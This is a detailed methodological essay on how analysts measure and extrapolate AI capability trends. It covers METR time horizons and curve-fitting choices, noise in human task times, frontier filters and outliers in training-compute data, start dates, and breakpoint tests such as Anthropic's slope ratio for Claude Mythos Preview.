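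Estimates of recent growth are much more sensitive to such errors. Going from one hour to 12 hours takes only 3.6 doublings, so if the 12-hour figure is twice what it should be, the true doubling time over that stretch is almost 40% longer. The January note reports a similar warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so he warns that a systematic error in estimating those times could distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025.

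Human task times have affected the measured pace of progress in one case. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using software engineers' estimates of how long each task would take. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. When METR's contractors tried some of the easiest SWE-bench tasks, they took much longer than the estimates. Underestimating the times for easy tasks makes weaker models' horizons too short, so later models appear to have improved faster than they did. The two suites also contain different tasks, so the human times may not explain the whole difference.

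Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, and expects that uncertainty to be enormous. METR's intervals do leave it out, but when ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included it, the models' intervals widened only slightly. One reason is that a horizon depends on many tasks, so independent errors in their lengths partly cancel out.

A bias shared by all the participants would not cancel out, and the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for such an error would shift the forecast by about eight months. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, though this is untested. If it did, those tasks would look too short and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one, which would count against Witkin's suspicion.

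Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. Few penalize a single mistake or limit the resources a model can use, and none involves working with other agents. METR lists these differences itself and scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these longer tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

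Results on the messier tasks better show how well models do ordinary work, but they still support METR's account of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. The comparison only covers models up to early 2025 and tasks that a program can score, so it can't rule out slower progress on even messier work.

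### How failures on easy tasks change the curve

Fitting the curve also involves choices, which METR reviewed in detail in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its method. Its software had been using regularisation, a penalty on extreme estimates like the one in the ECI. The penalty applied to steep slopes, so it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length and makes the horizon too high. The horizon is too low for weak models, which fail most of the tasks.

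METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling and shifts a forecast by about two months. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, so the mistake had also made recent progress look slightly faster than it was.

Failures on very easy tasks can flatten a curve in the same way. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet even strong models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures might keep the curve's predicted success rate low.

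METR showed the effect by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite, showed a substantial drop at 50%.

### Other curves

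METR tried about ten alternatives to its logistic fit. Some kept the logistic shape but assumed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or methods that assume no particular formula, such as a rolling average of success on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%, and by less for most other models. At seven months per doubling, those factors would shift a forecast by about four and seven months. The exponential trend doesn't come from the choice of curve, however, since many other curves also produce it, as a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out.

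To compare the alternatives, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each model's curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the model's success on the removed ones. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, until all the slopes were the same. Differences between the models' individual slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise. Fithian and Nguyen repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did best on 11.

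A shared slope puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. It also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two trends must have the same doubling time. A forecaster who uses a shared slope therefore can't cite the 80% trend as support for the 50% one.

### Correcting for noise in task lengths

Errors in human times also affect the curve, even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. The longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. This exaggerates the 50% horizons of models near the limit of the suite.

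In the simpler of two corrections, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't be the main reason for their high scores.

The more ambitious correction estimates what the horizon would be if the task lengths contained no noise. METR estimated how much noise the lengths already contained, added more in stages and refitted the curve to 200 artificial datasets at each stage. The horizon grew with the noise, and METR extrapolated that relationship back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

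This estimate is very uncertain. Doubling the noise left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged in some of the artificial datasets and raised it by 150% in others, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. More convincingly, the correction made the curves nearly agree. Opus 4.6's horizon was originally more than three hours longer with a separate slope for each model than with a shared one, but only 13 minutes longer after the correction. This suggests that noise in the task lengths explains much of the disagreement between the curves.

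The following table shows how much these choices matter for Opus 4.6. The last column gives the resulting delay in a forecast based on the model's 50% horizon, assuming the horizon doubles every seven months.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | none |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h | just over 2 h | 3 months |
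| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 4 months |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 5 months |
| Noise correction and shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 months |
| Noise correction, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 8 months |

Every alternative in the table lowers the 50% horizon, though counting failed human attempts would raise it again. The noise correction also affects the measured pace of progress, because it lowers the horizons of only the newest models. It removes about two thirds of a doubling, which is less than 5% of the growth since GPT-2 in 2019 but almost a fifth of the growth from one hour to 12. Claims that progress has recently sped up therefore need to be checked against this correction if they are based on horizons. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

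### Why equal multiples of time may not be equal steps

All these versions either assume or leave unexamined how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a person. In October 2026, Fithian and Nguyen estimated that relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that longer tasks never be easier on average, and used the same spline for every model. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

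The spline is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is so flat that a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon. Fithian and Nguyen found that a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at tasks of *any* length, even though the two are almost two doublings apart on METR's chart. Horizons could therefore grow unusually fast within this range while the models' underlying ability rose at its usual pace.

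One possible cause, suggested by METR's recordings, is that people can spend up to three quarters of a ten-minute task on instructions and submission. In that case, the time they take depends little on how hard the problem is.

The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Fithian and Nguyen tested two versions of their method on families of tasks left out of the fit, and both were more accurate than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

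Fithian and Nguyen criticize the unit more than the trend, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Because their ability scores match METR's log horizons so closely (R² = 0.996), METR's figures may be a better measure of general ability on the suite than of the literal length of task a model can do. Extrapolation is difficult because nobody knows what the conversion between ability and task length looks like beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch, horizons could jump from days to weeks after a modest improvement, while a steep stretch would slow their growth.

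### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" can have two meanings. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

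Suppose that half of all one-hour tasks are harder than average and half are easier, and that a model succeeds on 35% of the hard ones and 97% of the easy ones. On the logistic curve, its chance on a task of average difficulty is 80%, but its chance on a random one-hour task is only 66%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because success rates can't exceed 100%. When the chance on a task of average difficulty is 50%, the two effects balance and the definitions agree.

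In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon and that the marginal one was about ten times shorter. Moss refitted the data with a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence with prior assumptions, and let tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute.

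Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the standard method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that describing METR's figure as typical had been wrong, but still doubted that a plain logistic curve captures the marginal horizon properly.

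Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. It is also more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task without knowing whether it is unusually hard. But Barry's Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry thought the two statistical models disagreed because Moss's included tasks with estimated lengths and treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter horizons.

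The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore looks weak. METR's alternative curves and its noise correction also tend to raise the 80% horizon, which suggests the published figures are more likely too low than too high. Even in Moss's model, the choice of definition had a limited effect on timelines. In a scenario with faster-than-exponential growth, switching definitions moved the arrival of an extremely long horizon by about 0.9 years, because the typical and marginal horizons grow at a similar pace from different starting levels.

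## Deciding which models count: frontier filters, outliers and compute trends

Once each model has a score, the analyst has to decide which models to include in the trend. Training compute shows the effect of this choice clearly because measuring it requires no task suite or human baselines. It is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training, and for well-documented models, different counting methods usually agree within a factor of two or three. Even so, published doubling times for the 2010s and early 2020s range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

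### From 3.4 months to 5.7

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Its chart showed 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute.

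The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend line implied about ten doublings. By Lyzhov's estimates, the largest model of 2020, GPT-3, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then collected 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952 and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. At that rate, compute grows about 1,500-fold in five years, compared with about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate.

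To find the source of the gap, Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend using only their own data from OpenAI's period. They also fitted a separate trend to the very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. The table shows the resulting doubling times in months.

| Models | Sept. 2012 to Dec. 2017 | Dec. 2017 to Feb. 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Without the very large models | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
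| Very large models only (from late 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

In OpenAI's period, the doubling time estimated from 31 systems is nearly the same as the one from OpenAI's 15, so the bigger sample explains little of the gap between the two studies. Sevilla and colleagues say that either the longer period or the separate trend line for very large models is enough to explain it. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow this, but the central estimates suggest that the longer period is the main reason. Excluding the very large models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5 in OpenAI's period and doesn't change it in the longer one.

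Growth over the whole period is slower than in either half because the first fitted line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017 and the second starts at a twentieth of that. The drop probably comes from a change in the mix of models, not from developers suddenly shrinking their training runs, since the dataset has 31 systems from the first five years and 62 from the four-year extension. Sevilla and colleagues also had to choose models from 2020 onwards more subjectively, because it was too early to judge their importance.

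Sevilla and colleagues chose the very large models by eye. They then found a statistical cutoff that reproduced their selection, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of the same period on a logarithmic scale. They disclosed this and tried two lower cutoffs, which lengthened the doubling time for very large models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

The exact cutoff matters much less than the decision to fit a separate trend to the largest models. In early 2022, a forecaster could have expected these models to follow either the main trend or the separate one, which has a doubling time of 9.9 months in the paper's main results. A hundredfold increase in compute would take 38 months on the main trend and 66 months on the separate one.

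The slower line proved too low for two later frontier models. It stood at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022 and would have reached 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI, which now maintains the dataset, estimates that GPT-4 used ten times that much training compute and that Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months later, used about 13 times the line's value for its date. Both estimates are uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slowdown, which was based on 16 models, might be noise.

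### The AlphaGo systems and other outliers

Much of the remaining disagreement about the largest models concerns AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues kept both in their main analysis. The outliers they removed from it were unusually small models, at least two standard deviations below others of their time. By their count, this excluded five of the 123 systems, often from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek.

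The paper leaves out the two AlphaGo systems only in a side analysis of models that set a compute record. With both included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of a year for 2015 to 2022, but its results table gives 8.5 months. Without them, the table gives 7.5 months and the points lie much closer to the trend line. Removing the two systems also lengthened the list of records from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute to count.

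How far one model tilts a fitted line depends on its date as well as its size. If a model lies a distance δ above where it should be on the logarithmic scale, the slope changes by

change in slope = δ × (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ(tⱼ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the model's release date, t̄ is the average release date, and the sum runs over every model in the fit. An unusually large model makes the line steeper if it was released after the average date and flatter if it was released before. A model released exactly on the average date has no effect on the slope. AlphaGo Zero was near the end of OpenAI's chart but is near the start of any trend that begins in 2016 or 2017, so it can make growth look faster in one study and slower in another.

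In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one change of slope to models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released. Estimated growth after 2018 was 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo systems and 3.3-fold with them, so a hundredfold increase would take 39 months in the first case and 46 in the second. The two segments have to meet, so very high points just before the break raise the start of the later segment and reduce its slope. When Epoch allowed the line to jump at the break, the two estimates were closer, at 4.8-fold and 4.4-fold.

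Leaving out a model is defensible when the reason concerns how it was built or measured, and would still apply if the model had fallen on the trend line. Faulty measurement is such a reason, and so is being a different kind of system from those in the forecast. A high value alone is not, because a study of the frontier is a study of extreme values. Epoch dropped the AlphaGo systems because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data, which was unusual in machine learning. That is a good reason in a forecast about language models, but it has become weaker since 2024 because developers now train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the models also generate their own training data.

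The rule should also treat similar cases alike. Sevilla and colleagues dropped some small game-playing systems but kept the very large ones, explaining that they were interested in models that pushed the limits of compute. That reason is fair, but a filter that removes only small systems can only raise the average.

Readers can judge an exclusion if the analyst gives the headline figure with and without the excluded models, as Epoch did. A more general check is to refit the trend without each model in turn and report the range of results. If one model accounts for most of that range, the analyst should name it.

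### Epoch's current estimate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's summary of the findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The trend follows models in the top five by training compute, so the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow.

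This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.2-fold growth in the 2024 analysis, which covers every kind of AI and starts in 2018. Epoch AI's definition of "frontier" also varies. One version of its database page applies the label to models in the top ten by training compute at release, and another to the top five. This hardly affects the growth rate. In 2024, Epoch tried every cutoff from the top five to the top 20, and the results for 2010 to 2024 all fell between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

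### Compute that developers don't disclose

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, explains how to estimate compute when a developer hasn't published the total. The preferred method is to count operations. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are fragments of words. The 6 is the sum of two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, each used once, takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is Epoch's figure for GPT-3.

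The other main method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of chip time. Epoch assumed 30% of peak speed and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Since large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, this assumption alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.7. The two methods can agree well. For AlexNet, OpenAI's two estimates differed by about 7%.

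For many important models, there is too little information to use either method. Epoch AI based its compute figure for GPT-4 on second-hand reports, from which it roughly estimated the hardware and training time. For Claude 3 Opus, it used benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve relating scores to compute in models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would produce the new model's score.

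Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores can give too high a figure if the model was trained efficiently. If training methods keep improving, the estimates for recent models will be too high and the compute trend will look too steep. Epoch reduces this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

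Epoch grades its records by their uncertainty. A "confident" record has a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, a "likely" one a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one a factor of 31. GPT-4's record is graded speculative, and a factor of 31 is equivalent to just over two years of progress at fivefold annual growth.

An error that large in one model's estimate has little effect on a trend fitted to many models. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, and an analyst has 50 models spread evenly over six years. If the estimate for the newest model is ten times too high, the fitted growth rate rises to 5.2-fold a year. With only five models over the same period, it would rise to 6.8-fold.

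Errors that recent models share are more serious. If every estimate in the second half of those six years were three times too high, the fitted rate would be about 6.6-fold a year; if three times too low, it would be 3.8-fold. To calculate their confidence intervals, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a separate random factor between one half and two. This allows for independent errors but not shared ones.

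OpenAI's 2018 analysis includes a judgment call within a single data point. For Google's neural translation system, OpenAI multiplied its hardware-based compute estimate by about 32. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, so the right factor was between 10 and 100, and OpenAI took the geometric mean. Measured only from AlexNet to the translation system, about four years later, the doubling time is 3.5 months with this factor and 5.5 months without it. The effect on OpenAI's actual trend is smaller because the trend includes 13 other systems.

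Analysts can also keep only the reliable records. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted frontier compute using only records that Epoch had marked "confident", and found a doubling time of 5.3 months since 2010. Epoch's top-ten trend, which includes less certain estimates and covers almost the same years, has a doubling time of five months. Poor estimates therefore don't seem to have created the long-run trend. But the filtered data end in August 2024, so they can't be used to check the pace since then, and developers who disclose their compute may not be typical of those who don't.

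### What each frontier filter does to the slope

Epoch's 2024 analysis applied several filters to one database, which makes it possible to compare them. All the trends below end in May 2024.

| Models included | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 months | 39 months |
| Top ten at release since 2010 | 5.3× | 5.0 months | 33 months |
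| Far above others of their time (the 2022 cutoff) since 2010 | 3.7× | 6.4 months | 42 months |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months | 25 months |
| Top ten language models since mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months | 34 months |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | 10.9× | 3.5 months | 23 months |

Even the broadest filter, which includes everything, covers only the models that somebody put in a database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, its page on entry criteria, counts a model as notable if, for example, it has many citations or was expensive to train. Recent models have had little time to gather citations, so the ones that qualify may be disproportionately expensive, which would make the compute trend steeper. Adding many small recent models would make it less steep.

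A broad filter can also mix growth at the frontier with catch-up growth. The first language models in Epoch's trend used little compute compared with the largest AI systems of the time. Language model compute grew 9.5-fold a year as developers scaled the models up, but growth for the largest ones slowed to about fivefold a year after they reached the overall frontier around 2020. A forecaster who extrapolated the faster rate would be assuming that language models could keep catching up after they had reached the frontier.

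Keeping only record-setting models shows how far the best model has come, but it leaves few data points, so each one strongly affects the trend. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to compute records for this reason. Small errors in compute estimates can also change which models count as records. Lyzhov's estimates put GPT-3's compute at 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's, while OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

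Counting only record-setting models also favors those whose measurements were too high by chance. Suppose five models all have a true time horizon of ten hours, and their measurement errors are independent and typically amount to half a doubling. On average, the highest of the five measurements will be about 15 hours. If the errors typically amount to a full doubling, it will be about 22 hours. At seven months per doubling, these overestimates make a forecast about four and eight months too early, respectively. The effect is smaller if the models share the same errors, for instance because a task suite is easy for all of them.

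Such overestimates also make the slope too steep if measurements get noisier over time or if the number of candidates for each record grows. Both are plausible for time horizons, since the newest models are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. An overestimated record can also hide real progress for a while, because slightly better models with accurate scores don't get onto the chart.

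The top-*N* rule, which admits any model among the *N* largest or best at its release, is less sensitive to a single extreme result, but it still favours models with overestimated scores, especially near the cutoff. It can also admit too many models in the early years. Sevilla and colleagues had only 20 models for 2010 to 2016, so a top-ten rule would have admitted a large share of them, including some fairly ordinary ones that pull down the start of the trend line. Epoch's results barely changed between the top five and the top 20, which suggests that this bias is small for compute. Of the usual filters, the top-*N* rule is the best default for most forecasts about the frontier.

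Tracking only a company's flagship releases avoids choosing models by their scores, but the company's marketing then determines which models count. Epoch's compute trend for flagship GPT models has only five points, and its 90% interval runs from fourfold to almost 63-fold growth a year. Across all of OpenAI's top models, compute grew 5.3-fold a year. A new number in the name used to mean a much larger model, so the flagship trend consisted mostly of big jumps. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, earlier GPT releases were each roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Anyone extrapolating from the names would have expected GPT-5 to need about 10²⁷ FLOP. Analysts also have to decide whether to include unreleased models, as Anthropic does in its own capability trend.

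### A projection from models named "gpt"

To project AI capabilities to 2030, O'Neill and colleagues took METR's 80% time horizons for 32 models and fitted an exponential trend to the ten with "gpt" in their names. Their chart shows all 32 models, so a reader could easily assume that the line was fitted to all of them, but the supplement explains that it was fitted only to those ten.

The filter doesn't match any obvious definition of the frontier. Half of the ten models are versions of GPT-4, and another is gpt-oss-120b, a free-to-download OpenAI model that was less capable than GPT-5. Models from Anthropic and Google are missing, as are OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their names don't contain "GPT".

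In this case, the choice made almost no difference. The ten models give a doubling time of about seven months. Elsewhere in the same supplement, O'Neill and colleagues fitted all 32 models and got 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 7.8. Kwa and colleagues' original trend, which METR built from models it considered frontier, gives 6.7 months at the same success rate.

The paper projects that models will be roughly 200 times more capable than GPT-5 by 2030. At seven months per doubling, a 200-fold increase takes about 53 months. Over that period, a doubling time of 6.8 months gives about 230-fold growth, while the ends of the interval give about 120-fold and 480-fold. Sampling error therefore affects the projection much more than the filter does. Calling a model 200 times more *capable* is also a judgment, because the data support only the claim that it could complete tasks 200 times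 longer.

The results agree so well partly because both fits begin with GPT-2 in February 2019 and end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Models at the two ends of the data have the most influence on the slope, and the filter kept both. The filter could matter far more in a fit that starts in 2024, where leaving out o1 and o3 would remove most of OpenAI's recorded steps between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

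## Choosing the start date and deciding whether the pace has changed

A fitted trend also depends on where the data start. METR showed how much in its January 2026 update by estimating the doubling time of the 50% time horizon from three starting dates, using both its original task suite (version 1.0) and the expanded one (version 1.1).

| Models released | Doubling time, suite 1.0 | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Wait for tenfold growth, suite 1.1 |
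|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

The later the window starts, the faster the growth. Changing the task suite made no difference to the doubling time over the longest window but cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons, and the early end of the long trend stayed where it was. Among the models it did rerun, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Both versions of GPT-4 date from 2023, so their lower horizons make the trend since 2023 steeper but hardly change the slope of the long trend, because they fall near its middle.

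The models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak agreement because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs.

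METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026. This is shorter than the January figure for models since 2023 but longer than the January figure for models since 2024, so whether it counts as a speed-up depends on which of them is the baseline.

A later start date would have raised Cotra's January forecast considerably. Cotra started from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, and predicted the best horizon at the end of 2026, about 13 months later. At the pace measured on the newer suite since 2019, the horizon would reach 21 hours by then. It would reach 42 hours at the pace since 2023 and 116 hours at the pace since 2024. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, close to the long-run trend, and an 80th percentile of 40 hours, below the 42 hours projected from the pace since 2023.

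### Long windows and short ones

The argument for a long window is mainly statistical. Suppose *n* models are spread evenly over a window of length *W*, and their scores typically miss the trend line by σ. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far chance could move it, is then about

standard error ≈ σ × √12 / (W × √n)

If developers release models at a steady rate, halving the window also halves the number of models, so the error grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. METR's intervals are also relatively wider for shorter windows. On the old suite, the interval's width is 31% of the estimate for the full period and 50% of the estimate for the window since 2023. METR gave no interval for the window since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, points out that METR first suggested a 2024 speed-up on the basis of only six models.

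A short window also depends heavily on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a March correction that shortened recent models' horizons more than older ones'. The correction had little effect on a trend that starts in 2019 but would matter more in one that starts in 2024.

The unit may also exaggerate recent growth. Fithian found that task difficulty for models hardly rose with task length between two and 30 minutes, so horizons could grow quickly through that range without unusual progress. On the new suite, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes, and Opus 4.5 has one of five hours and 20 minutes. About two and a half of the six doublings between them happened below 30 minutes. But the easy range can't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a one-hour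 horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 came nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days entirely above that range. Two models are weak evidence for an exact pace, but 113 days is much shorter than 196.

A long window has a different weakness, since it averages over conditions that may no longer hold. If horizons doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for two years, the average doubling time over all seven years would be 5.8 months. That figure describes neither period and would be a poor guide to the eighth year.

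Recent conditions may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on compute. Developers can move spending from one kind of training to another only until most of it has moved. A forecaster who accepts this argument could use the short window for the next few months and the long one for later years, but would have to judge when to switch, because the data don't determine it.

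### Placing a breakpoint

An analyst who thinks the pace has changed can keep all the data and let the trend line's slope change at a chosen date, called a breakpoint. Analysts place breakpoints by eye, at the date of a known event, or with a statistical criterion.

Placing a break by eye is quick, and sometimes the bend is obvious, but two people may see it in different places. A known event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, gives a reason for the date that doesn't depend on the shape of the chart. But there are usually several suitable events to choose from, and their effects may appear late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 2024 acceleration to April in the Epoch Capabilities Index and to October in METR's time horizons, although it links both to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

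With a statistical criterion, a computer tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best. It then checks whether the bent line is enough of an improvement over a straight one to justify the extra complexity. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* did this for METR's record-setting models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a similar test. For a fitted line, the criterion is

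BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here *n* is the number of models, *k* is the number of quantities the analyst fits, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the models and the line. The analyst chooses the line with the lower score. A bent line usually fits two more quantities than a straight one, the second slope and the date of the break. To get a lower score, it has to reduce RSS by at least 31% with 14 models, or 20% with 30 models.

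*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that the bent line did clearly better, both on this criterion and on what the post calls a "bro just look at it" assessment. That is reasonable evidence of a bend, but the two tests aren't independent, because fitting the visible bend is also what lowers the squared error.

Placing the break after seeing the data makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Suppose an analyst spots a bend, fixes the break there and counts only the second slope as an extra parameter. With 14 models, the bent line then needs to reduce the error by just 17% to be preferred over the straight line. The formula doesn't account for the analyst having chosen the date by looking at the data.

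The same problem affects significance tests. If an analyst tested ten break dates on a perfectly steady trend, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would look significant 40% of the time. Nearby dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A formal search can correct for the dates it tried, but not easily for the analyst's decision to look for a break only because a new model had scored surprisingly well, which is the kind of choice Gelman and Loken describe.

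The safest approach is to fix the break date first and then estimate the new slope from models released after that choice is made. This takes time, and people usually want to know about an acceleration as soon as it begins.

### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this difficulty when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6 and four and a half months after Opus 4.5. The company tracks its progress with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend:

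AECI(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before the breakpoint τ, so the slope is *b* before τ and *b* + *c* afterwards. The slope ratio is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means scores rise twice as fast as before.

For Mythos Preview, the same scores gave a slope ratio of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. Progress that used to take two years would take about 13 months at the first ratio and less than six months at the second.

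The answers differ so much because putting the break closer to an unusually high score spreads the gain over less time, which raises the ratio of the new pace to the old. Anthropic's trend up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which is roughly five months of extra progress. If the extra progress came in the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, the total for that period is about nine and a half months of progress, a ratio of 2.1. If it came in only the two months since Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.6. These rough figures don't match Anthropic's exactly, because its fit also adjusts the line to the other models, but the cause is the same.

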